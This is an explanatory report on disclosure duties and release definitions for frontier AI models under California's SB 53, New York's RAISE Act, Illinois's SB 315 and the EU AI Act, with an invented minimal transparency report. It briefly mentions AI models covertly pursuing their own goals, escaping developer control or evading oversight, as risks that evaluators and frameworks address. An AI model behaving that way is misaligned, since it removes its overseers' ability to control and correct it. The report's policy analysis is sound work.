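# Disclosure Rules and Release Practices for Capable AI Models Sold Commercially

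## Models, access and the reasons for disclosure

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence models usually run them on servers they control and sell access over the internet, rather than distributing copies. Some models are available to anyone who can pay, and others only to selected customers. Companies keep other models for their own staff. In all these cases, outsiders know little about a model beyond what its maker chooses or is required to disclose. Disclosure rules are the laws and company promises that determine how much the maker must disclose, to whom and when.

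### Weights, APIs and products

A model consists of a program and a very large set of numbers, called weights. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the law known as SB 53, defines a weight as a number that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. In training, a computer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through the model and nudges the weights, over and over, towards better predictions. Nearly everything the model can do lies in the weights. Whoever has a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model, alter it and strip out its safeguards, and the developer has no way to call the copy back. Developers guard them accordingly: of twelve companies with published safety policies, eleven had written in measures to protect their weights, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). (METR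 is a nonprofit that tests AI models.)

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper for the British defence institute RUSI, call such models open. They call a model closed when outsiders can reach it only through a controlled interface such as a chat product or an API (application programming interface). With an API, a customer's software sends a request to the provider's servers, which run the model and return its reply. The customer sees only the request and the reply. If the provider swaps in a different model, the customer has no file to inspect and must rely on the label or notice that the answers have changed.

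Hurel and colleagues reserve the word "system" for the product people use, which a company makes by building a model into an application with its own user interface, data and safety filters. One model can power a chat assistant, a programming tool and a bank's help desk, and the risks differ in each. The distinction affects who must disclose, because the American state laws on frontier models put their duties on whoever trains the model. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide, notes that buying an ordinary AI application does not automatically bring a business under New York's developer requirements.

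State lawmakers chose to identify the models by size, measured in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, would need a little under four months to perform that many. The count includes later rounds of training, such as fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good answers). A company that trains such a model is a frontier developer. If it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has extra duties.

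Lawmakers use compute as a rough proxy for capability, which is their main concern. The California Legislature conceded in the bill's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may also pose catastrophic risks one day.

### One model from training to sale

When a large frontier developer in California trains a new model to sell, at first only the staff working on the training run need to know that the model exists. Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a large enough training run, but it does not have to publish a report on the model until it deploys it, so the public may hear nothing about the model for months.

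Developers often test unfinished versions of a model. METR found that nine of the twelve policies it reviewed addressed when or how often to run tests, usually during training, before deployment and after it. Some testing needs to happen early because safeguards may be required before a model is finished. OpenAI's policy, for instance, requires safeguards during development for models that reach its "Critical" capability level, whether or not the company plans to release them.

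Then employees outside the training team begin to use the model for their own work, perhaps before training has finished. Many more people now know about it, but they all work for the company. The public still learns of it only through an announcement or a leak. One government body, California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), may learn something about the model, because a large frontier developer must send it a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule.

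Outside testers usually examine a model next. Hurel and colleagues describe a young field of evaluation organisations, including Apollo Research, which looks for models that covertly pursue their own goals, and Irregular, which concentrates on cybersecurity. Governments also test models. The UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has examined models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. A few outsiders, some of them officials, can therefore know a model well before any customer uses it. The terms that private evaluators accept to get access largely determine what they may say about the model in public.

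In a limited preview the developer lets chosen customers use the model for their own purposes. They and their employees now know of it, and the rest of the world often does too, because the company announces the preview or because the law already counts it as a release. (SB 53 sets no minimum number of customers.)

When a model goes on general sale, it gets a public name and a price. The developer normally also publishes a system card, which some companies call a model card, reporting on the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Customers and the public still know less than the developer, because they have only the developer's account and what they can learn by using the model, while the weights and most of the raw test results stay inside the company. The developer may also keep changing the model after publishing the card.

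Real models do not always keep to this order. Testing and internal use overlap, and some models never get past internal use at all.

### Who needs to know

Customers need to know what they are buying. A software firm that builds on a model wants to know what the model is meant for, which uses the developer forbids, and when the model has changed, since an application that worked on one version may fail on the next.

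The public has a different claim to disclosure, because many of the people who would suffer from the worst outcomes have never dealt with the developer and can't avoid the risk by not subscribing. SB 53 concerns "catastrophic risk", roughly the risk that a frontier model contributes materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a kind listed in the law, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. The California Legislature linked public information to accountability and trust, and noted that companies already do internal research on the effects of their technology.

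Outside researchers need access more than they need documents. They can look for gaps in method by reading a system card, but they have to run tests themselves to find out whether the results hold up. Some tests need only black-box access, where the researcher sends queries and reads the replies. Others need access to some of the model's internal workings (grey-box access) or to the weights, training data and development records (white-box access). Hurel and colleagues cite three roles that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives outside researchers: confirming that the developer's own tests are sound, trying independent methods, and supplying skills the developer lacks. They add that commercial pressure and the pace of development may leave well-meaning developers with blind spots. Google supported their project, so this concern is not limited to the industry's opponents.

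Governments want to learn of dangerous model abilities and accidents while officials can still respond. The California Legislature gave this reason for requiring prompt incident reports. Officials can also receive details that would be unwise to publish.

The large developers were publishing safety policies before anyone required them to, so the case for disclosure does not settle whether a law is needed. The California Legislature acknowledged this voluntary reporting but found it too inconsistent across companies to protect the public. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, defends mandatory transparency as the right place to start with a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. However, a duty to disclose does not by itself stop anyone from selling a dangerous model. SB 53 goes a little further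 by requiring large frontier developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish, though the developers write those frameworks themselves.

### Reasons to withhold

Developers have their own reasons for disclosing less, since a full account of how a company trained a model would help its competitors build the next one. When California passed its law, the law firm Latham & Watkins warned clients in *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) that developers would probably have to balance the new duties against the risk of giving away trade secrets.

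Security is another reason, and it affects access as much as publication. Hurel and colleagues list seven kinds of risk that come with letting outsiders test a closed model, including theft of the model, stolen login details, and access that stays open after the work has ended. They argue that developers restrict access because they fear a breach, which leaves evaluators without the information they need to do the job properly.

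Some test results are also dangerous to publish. METR found that biological weapons are among the threats that safety policies most commonly cover. Companies test whether their models can help make these weapons, and a report that set out exactly which steps a model explained well, and which phrasing got past its safeguards, would help someone trying to make one.

SB 53 allows for all of these reasons. A developer may redact parts of a document to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those same concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (2026) lists the same grounds for redaction in New York, as does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* for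 Illinois.

Some grounds for withholding information are more convincing than others. Trade secrecy is probably the easiest to claim too broadly, because the company has money at stake and readers of the published version cannot see what is missing. From 2028, Illinois will partly remedy this by requiring that independent auditors get the unredacted documents. The security and misuse arguments are stronger, but mostly against public disclosure. They are much weaker against disclosure to a government office that can keep the information secret, which is presumably why the state laws have a confidential channel as well as a public one.

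### The rules as of December 2026

One American law on frontier models, California's SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. It requires developers to publish safety frameworks and model reports, and to submit certain reports to the state in confidence.

New York's RAISE Act places broadly similar duties on developers. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) gives an effective date of 1 January 2027, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state has already opened the portal where large developers must register by that day. Illinois's SB 315 follows the same template and adds yearly independent audits. It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the framework and audit duties start a year later.

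The European Union's 2024 AI Act is a general law on AI. Its rules for companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market have applied since August 2025. The accompanying Code of Practice is voluntary and already in use, and its signatories promise specific measures such as setting measurable tiers of risk.

Voluntary commitments are promises that companies have made without a statute requiring them. Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published policies.

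The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, as Keith (2026) confirmed at the start of December in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. The federal attempts to override state laws have so far come from an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out. A bill called the FRONTIER Act could change that. One of its sponsors is reworking it to displace only state laws weaker than itself, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

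Each of these rules determines what triggers a duty to disclose, what the developer must disclose, and who receives the disclosure. Under SB 53, all three can differ considerably for the same model, depending on who uses it. While only the developer's staff use the model, an assessment of catastrophic risk triggers the duty, and the developer must send a summary to a state office, which must restrict it to personnel with a need to know. Once an outside customer has access to the model for use, that access triggers a duty to publish a report on the developer's website.

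## When a model counts as released in law

California and the European Union define a model's release differently, and neither follows the everyday meaning, which is that the public can use the model. In California, a model counts as released once someone outside the company has access to use it. In the EU, most duties begin when a company first supplies the model commercially, although some uses inside the company can also count.

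### "Deploy" in California and New York

SB 53 defines deployment in section 22757.11 of California's Business and Professions Code. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer deploys a frontier model by making it "available to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Giving a third party access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model is not deployment.

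The test is availability, so a developer has deployed a model as soon as a third party can use it, even if nobody has logged in, paid or heard an announcement. A secret sale to one buyer meets the definition, as does a public launch. The definition also covers the two usual ways to supply a model: API access, which lets customers use it, and downloadable weights, which let people copy and modify it.

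Use by the developer's own staff falls outside the definition, since employees are not a third party in the ordinary sense. Another part of the Act supports this reading. It requires a large developer's safety framework to cover the decision "to deploy a frontier model or use it extensively internally", and the words "or use it extensively internally" would be redundant if internal use were a kind of deployment. Internal use is subject to separate duties.

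The Legislature did not define "third party", and several of the hard cases below depend on what the term means. It instructed courts to construe the Act liberally to achieve its purposes, one of which is greater transparency, so in a doubtful case a court has some reason to treat access as deployment. But a doubtful case may take a long time to reach a court, because only the Attorney General can sue for the Act's penalties. The Act authorises Cal OES to make regulations only about which federal reporting rules can stand in for California's.

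The amended text of New York's RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's definition of "deploy", its exclusion for development and evaluation, and its rule that the public report is due before or at the moment of deployment. The Governor signed the act on 19 December 2025 and the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Like California's law, the amended text does not define "third party", but a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services could define the term under its general power to make rules.

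New York adds a geographical limit, because its Act applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the Act as applying to developers who make their models available in New York. The statute is broader, since it also covers a model that a company builds or runs in New York only for its own use.

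New York also has a filing requirement that can apply before deployment. A large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, so it may have to file while a model is still in training. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but the statute does not require it to list models. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed, but the list will not show whether any of them has an unreleased model.

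### Three European terms

The EU's AI Act has three terms where the American laws have one. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the definitions in its online copy of the Act. "Making available on the market" means supplying a model or system, paid or free, for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity. "Placing on the market" means doing this for the first time, so a company places a model on the market once but may make it available many times.

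"Putting into service" applies to AI systems, the applications that companies build around models, and not to models as such. It means supplying a system to the organisation that will use it, for its first use, or, in the wording that SpringLex (2024) reproduces, supplying it "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". A company can therefore put a system into service without any outside customer. (The vocabulary is a trap for anyone who reads both laws. In SB 53 the developer deploys a model, while a "deployer" in the AI Act is whoever uses a system in its work.)

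Suppose a Californian developer opens its API to European customers in March. The developer has now placed the model on the market. When another customer signs up in June, the developer makes the model available again but doesn't place it on the market again. In September, a software firm uses the API to build a claims-handling tool. The firm puts a system into service when it delivers the tool to a German insurer.

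Placing a general-purpose model on the market triggers most of the duties that apply to it, wherever the company is based. The Act exempts research, testing and development before that point, but under Article 2(8), which AGORA also reproduces, the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. A developer therefore can't keep a model outside the Act indefinitely by calling its first customers testers.

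The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which it issued in July 2025, contain nine examples of placing on the market. Six of them concern ways of delivering the model itself for the first time in the EU:

- in a software library or package
- through an API
- as an upload to a public catalogue or repository for download
- as a physical copy
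- through a cloud computing service
- as a copy on the customer's own infrastructure

In two more examples, the model is built into a product, one a chatbot on a website and the other a mobile app in an app store. In the ninth example, the company delivers nothing to anyone but uses the model for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for third parties, or that affect the rights of people in the EU.

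The Commission also counts a model as placed on the EU market if its developer supplies it to a firm outside the EU, and that firm builds it into a product and sells the product in the EU. The model is placed on the market when the product is. The developer is responsible as the model's provider unless it has clearly and unequivocally ruled out use in the EU, in which case the firm that made the product becomes the provider.

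The Commission's guidelines do not bind courts. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, and the Commission says that its own examples are subject to case-by-case assessment. But the Commission alone enforces these duties and intends to base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a developer that ignored them would be taking a risk.

### Recital 97 and internal use

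The Commission's ninth example comes from Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles. Recitals guide interpretation but are not themselves binding.

Under the recital, a company places its own model on the market when it builds the model into its own system and then makes that system available or puts it into service. Putting into service includes own use, so this rule alone would cover a company's in-house tools. The recital therefore exempts a company from the duties for models when it uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product or service to third parties, as long as the use does not affect the rights of natural persons.

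A developer can use an unreleased model without the model counting as released only if the use does not affect people's rights and is not essential to a product or service. Summarising the minutes of staff meetings probably meets both conditions. Screening job applicants in Dublin does not, because it affects their rights. Customer support that depends on the model also fails, because it is essential to a service. Writing code for the next product is harder to classify, because the recital does not specify how much a product must depend on a process for that process to be essential.

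The next sentence is harder to interpret. It provides that models with systemic risk, the EU's category for the most advanced models, "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", as quoted by Mishcon de Reya. "Always" could mean that the exemption for internal processes does not cover these models. But "relevant" could limit the obligations to those that already apply to a model on the market, in which case the exemption would still cover them. The Commission's ninth example does not settle the question because it does not distinguish systemic-risk models from others.

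Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, examines the arguments on each side and concludes that it is open whether the Act covers models deployed only internally. The arguments for coverage draw on the Act's references to putting systems into service and to output used in the EU. The arguments against rely mainly on the exemptions for scientific research and for development before a model reaches the market. The answer matters for the models in this report because any general-purpose model large enough to be a frontier model in California is also above the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk.

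### Size thresholds

New York shares California's thresholds of 10^26 training operations and $500 million in revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the earlier version of the act defined large developers by compute; the revenue test was added later. Both states use revenue from the previous calendar year, so a fast-growing company is not classified as a large frontier developer right away. A company with revenue, including affiliates, of $400 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 would not become one until January 2028. Until then, it would have to publish only the shorter report.

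The EU's thresholds are lower. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if training it took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Training a model with one billion parameters (here meaning weights) on a large body of data takes roughly that much compute. A model that can only transcribe speech does not qualify even if its training took 10^24 operations, while an unusually versatile model can qualify with fewer than 10^23 operations.

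The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has systemic risk. The developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a smaller model if its capabilities or impact are comparable. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the threshold, which may be before training begins. At least one European duty can therefore arise well before release, though the Commission's *General FAQ* describes it as applying to models "to be placed on the EU market".

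A capable model can fall below the American threshold through distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or piece of a word, and generating text takes roughly two. Suppose a developer trains a model with 1 trillion parameters on 50 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10^12 × 5 × 10^13 = 3 × 10^26 operations, and keeps it in-house. The developer uses this model to generate 5 trillion tokens of worked answers, then trains a new model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens that include those answers. The developer sells access to the small model, which may keep much of the large one's ability.

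| What counts towards the small model | Operations | Above 10^25 (EU)? | Above 10^26 (California, New York)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own training | 6.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Also the large model's work in writing the answers | 1.63 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Also the large model's training | 3.16 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

SB 53 counts later rounds of training only when they are applied to "a preceding foundation model", and the small model has its own fresh weights. The first row is therefore the most natural count, and the second would make no difference in California. Under the first row, the developer would owe no transparency report for the small model, however capable it was, but would still be a frontier developer because it had trained the large one. New York's drafting history also supports this reading. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE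 Act)* notes that the original bill expressly covered distilled models and the final law does not.

In the EU, the third row is at least arguable. The Commission names distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. It therefore treats everything a provider develops downstream of a large initial training run as the same model. If that includes the small model, the developer has a systemic-risk model on the European market. Even under the first row, the small model is well above 10^23 operations, so the developer has the basic duties that apply to general-purpose models.

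These thresholds may change. The California Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update SB 53's definitions. It must consider whether people other than the developer could verify that a model is covered. The present test is weak on this point because outsiders can rarely measure how much compute a company used. The Department must also align its recommendations with any definition in federal law, such as one the FRONTIER Act might introduce, as far as that suits SB 53's purposes. The Legislature would have to make any change.

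### When an update needs a new report

Treating every revision of a model as a release would produce a great many reports. California and New York require a new report only for a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. Neither state defines the phrase, but large developers must describe in their published frameworks how they determine whether a change is substantial enough.

The developer therefore makes the first decision, under criteria it wrote. Suppose its framework counted a change as substantial only if the model reached a new level of risk in the developer's own tests. The developer could then greatly improve the model's programming ability and sell the result under the old report. Outsiders could object to the criteria, which are public, but without the test results they would have trouble checking how the developer applied them.

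The Attorney General can still seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation in California if a large developer departs from its own framework, so the developer can't ignore the criteria it set. Whether the Attorney General could challenge a criterion that was too lax from the start is less clear. The Legislature told developers to explain how they decide, which favours the developer. But the duty to publish applies to any substantially modified version, with no mention of the developer's opinion, and courts must read the Act liberally. I think the argument against the developer is stronger in an extreme case, such as a framework under which no update could ever qualify, but the Act does not define how lax a criterion must be before it can be challenged.

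Smaller frontier developers must also report on a substantially modified version, but they don't have to publish a framework, so there may be no written criteria. Neither state's Act imposes civil penalties on them.

An update can also turn an ordinary model into a frontier model. If a company trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and later used another 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26. The company would have to issue its first report when it offered the new version to customers, even if users noticed little change.

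In the EU, an update by a model's original developer does not count as a new placing on the market. The Commission treats it as the same model from the start of its large initial training run through all the provider's later work on it. The developer must keep its documentation current and, for a systemic-risk model, keep assessing the risks. This approach avoids arguments about which updates are substantial, but it also means no update automatically triggers a new public document.

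A company that alters another company's model becomes a provider in its own right if the alteration significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a change as significant if it takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the cut-off is 10^25. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant EU threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a systemic-risk model. The Commission acknowledges that few alterations are currently that large.

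### Four hard cases

Suppose a testing firm gets an unreleased model to measure its hacking skills, and a month later its staff start using it to write software for clients. The original access is clearly outside SB 53's definition of deployment. The later use is not evaluation, but the exclusion seems to depend on the developer's primary purpose in giving access, and the developer may not know that the use has changed. If the firm is breaking its contract, it would be odd to say that the developer has deployed the model. If the developer finds out and leaves the access open, its argument that it has not deployed the model is much weaker. The Act does not say when to judge the primary purpose or how much other use "primary" allows, which is also a problem for companies that test unnamed models on the public. In the EU, a developer that knowingly allowed the client work would probably have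 placed the model on the market, since even free supply counts.

Suppose one parent company owns both the developer and an online retailer, and the retailer's staff start using the model. SB 53 defines an "affiliate" as a company under common control, but uses the term only to add up revenue. A developer could argue that because the law treats the group as one business for revenue, it should do the same for access. I think the stronger argument is that the retailer is a "third party", because a separate company is one in ordinary legal usage and the Legislature defined affiliates without exempting them. The text does not settle the question. The Commission's examples do not cover transfers within a group either, though the ninth would apply if the retailer's service to shoppers came to depend on the model.

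**Contractors on the developer's premises.** Neither law's test depends on where people work. If the contractors are helping to train or test the model, SB 53's exclusion applies and the developer has not deployed it. If they are using it to run the developer's payroll, the answer is less certain because contractors are legally separate from the company, but "internal use" is the more natural description because the work is the developer's own. Definitions outside the statute vary on this point. Pistillo quotes one that confines internal models to employees and "perhaps to a few external experts", and another, from Meta, that refers to "Meta personnel". The argument for internal use would not hold if a consultancy's staff worked in the developer's building but used the model for the consultancy's other clients. In the EU, the payroll work would raise the Recital 97 questions, including whether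 the use affects the workers' rights.

Some consumer products run on a model that users cannot reach directly. The Commission's guidelines largely settle this case for the EU. A company that puts its own model inside a chatbot or app and offers that product in the EU has placed the model on the market. SB 53 has no equivalent provision. The case that a chatbot's model has been deployed is strong, because customers send it questions and receive its answers, which is use in any normal sense. The case is weaker when customers have less contact with the model, such as when a photo app uses it to sort pictures overnight, or when a publisher that trained its own frontier model uses it to write a guidebook and sells only the finished text. The book's buyers have no access to the model, so the publisher has probably not deployed it under SB 53. In the EU, the same publisher would probably have placed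 the model on the market if writing the text was essential to the book it sold there.

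## What a developer must publish

A frontier developer in California must publish a transparency report on a new model by the time the first outside customer gets access. Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework that covers all their frontier models. New York and Illinois have copied most of these duties. In the EU, developers publish a summary of the training data but share most of the technical detail only with officials and businesses that build on the model.

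### The transparency report

Section 22757.12(c) of California's Business and Professions Code, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025), lists seven items that every frontier developer must include:

- the developer's website
- a way for a person to contact the developer
- the model's release date
- the languages it supports
- the kinds of output it supports, such as text or images
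- its intended uses
- any restrictions or conditions that apply generally to its use

A company selling a model would normally advertise most of this. The list covers outputs but not inputs, so the report need not mention whether the model accepts images or speech. The list includes only restrictions that apply generally, not terms negotiated with a single customer.

The model's name is not on the list either, but the Act requires the developer to publish the report "clearly and conspicuously". A developer that identified a model only by its release date and intended uses would struggle to meet that standard if nobody could match the report to a product.

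A large frontier developer must add four summaries:

- the assessments of catastrophic risk that it carried out on the model under its own framework
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part
- the other steps it took to meet the framework's requirements for that model

These summaries concern catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines narrowly. A developer that found its model gave poor medical advice or treated job applicants unfairly would not have to report either finding. The law doesn't require a developer to hire outside evaluators for each model, but a developer that used none must say so. If it used any, it doesn't have to name them.

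The California Act expressly allows the developer to publish all of this inside a larger document, such as a system card. It also encourages, but does not require, developers to match or exceed the industry's best practices in these disclosures.

The Act requires a new report for a substantially modified version, but it does not expressly require a developer to correct an old report when later tests on the same version give worse results. The Act's ban on false statements may fill part of this gap, because a developer that kept repeating a reassuring result after learning it was wrong could hardly claim good faith.

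### The framework, false statements and penalties

The framework describes how the company manages catastrophic risk across all its frontier models, and it must cover ten topics. Four concern testing: how the company sets the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, what safeguards it applies when a model reaches one, how it reviews both before deployment or extensive internal use, and how it uses outside assessors. Three more are the security of unreleased weights, the response to critical safety incidents, and the risks of internal use, including that a model could evade the company's oversight. The last three are technical standards, internal governance, and how the company updates the framework and decides when a modified model needs a new report.

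The Act requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, which could take a paragraph or twenty pages. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists the proper level of detail among the choices California still has to make in implementing the law.

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer can therefore loosen its own rules up to a month before it has to tell the public.

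Frontier developers of any size may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their framework. The ban extends beyond the documents the Act requires, so it could apply to a blog post or a sales pitch. A developer has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances.

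The ban does not create a general duty to be candid about unreleased models. A company that stays silent about one has made no statement, so it has not broken the ban. A company that falsely denied having a more capable model in-house would break it only if the denial misled people about catastrophic risk, as it might, for example, if the company meant to reassure people worried about such a model.

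A large developer that fails to publish a compliant document, makes a banned statement or departs from its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The Act has no rule for counting violations, so a report missing three items could be one violation or three. For a company with revenue just over the $500 million threshold, a single maximum penalty would be about 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the biggest developers it would be a far smaller share. Smaller frontier developers are exempt from these penalties, but since SB 53 leaves other laws in place, a false claim to customers could still break consumer protection law.

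### Redactions

Section 22757.12(f) allows a developer to redact text only when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe and justify the redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

Suppose a developer writes in a draft report that its model gave useful help with one step in making a pathogen. The developer can remove the name of the step on public safety grounds. It would then add a note that it had withheld one detail of a biological test because the detail could help an attacker. It would have a much weaker case for removing the fact that it ran the test.

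However, the Act requires only summaries of the assessments and results, so the developer can more easily leave the finding out and write only that the model "did not reach our biological risk threshold." Because it has removed nothing from the published document, it has no redaction to describe, and the five-year rule does not apply to the missing detail. The redaction rule therefore does little to constrain brief reports, and has more effect on a developer that writes a full report first and then wants to publish a shorter one.

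SB 53 also does not require the developer to send the unredacted version to any official. The developer must keep that version in case the Attorney General investigates later. Until then, only the developer judges whether each redaction was necessary.

The rule doesn't allow a developer to withhold the whole report, because it permits only redactions "to those documents" that the developer publishes. A fully blacked-out page would probably fail the test of necessity. A release date, for instance, is unlikely to still be a trade secret once customers are using the model. A different clause can remove the duty to publish entirely, since the Act does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a contract between the developer and a federal government entity.

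### The shortest report that would comply

Larkfield, an invented company with revenue of $2 billion, is about to sell API access to a new frontier model called Heron 2. Its lawyers want to publish as little as possible. They post this on the company's website:

> We released Heron 2 on 1 March 2027. Our website address is at the top of this page, and our contact form is at the foot. The model supports English, Spanish and Japanese and produces text. It is intended for writing, analysis and programming, and customers must follow our usage policy. Under our framework, we tested whether the model could help make weapons of mass destruction, commit serious crimes without supervision, or evade control. It reached none of our risk thresholds. One outside firm ran some of the cyberattack tests. Our safety committee reviewed the results and approved the release.

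The report is about 100 words long and has an entry for each of the eleven items. A developer below the revenue threshold could stop after the restrictions, at about 45 words. The last paragraph is the most open to challenge. The Act sets no minimum length for a summary, but courts must interpret it liberally in favour of its purposes, and the Attorney General could argue that one sentence on the results of a long series of tests does not summarise them.

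A buyer who read the report would not know how many parameters Heron 2 has or how much compute Larkfield used to train it. The buyer could only guess that training took more than 10^26 operations, since SB 53 requires a report only for models above that threshold, but a developer could voluntarily publish one for a smaller model.

The buyer would learn very little about the tests. Suppose Larkfield's framework treats a score of 50% on a hacking test as dangerous. The sentence about results would be true whether Heron 2 had scored 5% or 49%. The report also leaves out how many attempts the model had at each task, whether its safeguards were switched on, and whether Larkfield tested the final version or an earlier one. It doesn't say which outside firm took part, how long the firm had, or whether the firm could see more than the model's replies.

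A business customer may care more about other omissions from the report: the model's error rates on ordinary tasks, the date when its training data ends, and how long Larkfield will keep this version running. The customer may be able to negotiate for some of this in the contract. A member of the public has no contract and has to rely on the report, the framework and whatever else Larkfield chooses to publish.

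### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act requires the same seven items and four summaries from 1 January 2027, with the same ban on false statements. The New York State Senate's text is slightly stricter on frameworks, requiring a large developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each of the ten topics, whereas California requires a description of how it "approaches" them. Developers will probably want to use one framework for both states, so the New York wording could also affect what Californians read. New York's new office may also consider requiring developers to publish more, such as information after a critical safety incident, if it finds that this would help safety and transparency. Its rules could therefore add to the minimum without another statute. SB 53 gives Cal OES no comparable power.

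The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly repeated the eleven items and also required developers to provide the four summaries in a machine-readable format, to make claims about models easier to verify. A researcher could then use software to collect every developer's reports. The rule doesn't standardise the content, though, so Larkfield's one-sentence results would comply in the right file format.

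| Public duty | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Safety framework | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |
| Yearly audit report | None | None | Audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty, first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum penalty, later violations | $1 million each | $3 million each | $3 million each |

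The 2028 start date in the Illinois Act applies to the framework and the audits but not to the transparency report, so the report seems to be due as soon as the Act takes effect in 2027. However, a large developer's report must summarise assessments conducted under its framework, which Illinois doesn't require until a year later. A developer already covered by California's law can use the framework it has published there, but one with no framework could argue that it has nothing to summarise yet.

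The audit report will be a new kind of public document. Each year, a large developer must hire an auditor with no financial ties to it, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The auditor checks compliance with both the transparency duties and the framework, and can see unredacted documents and other records it reasonably needs. In principle, an auditor could compare Larkfield's sentence about results with the tests it is based on.

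The auditor then writes a report on whether the developer substantially complied, where it departed from the requirements, and why. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a high-level summary of the findings. The state's emergency management agency and Attorney General also receive the redacted copy, so the auditor may be the only outsider who sees the unredacted material.

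New York and Illinois will also publish lists of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements. Both statutes keep contact details off the public list, but neither expressly excludes information about major owners, so a privately held developer's investors may become public.

### Training data

California's separate law on training data, AB 2013, has applied since 1 January 2026. According to the California Legislature's digest of SB 53, a developer must post documentation about the data it used to train a generative AI system or service before making it publicly available to Californians. The duty covers systems released since 1 January 2022 and applies again to each substantial modification.

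AB 2013 has no compute threshold, so it also covers models far too small for SB 53. The developer must publish a high-level summary of its datasets, including who owns them or where they came from and roughly how many data points they contain. The developer must also disclose whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information, whether it bought or licensed the data, when it collected the data, and whether it used synthetic data (data generated by software). It doesn't have to list individual books, articles or pictures.

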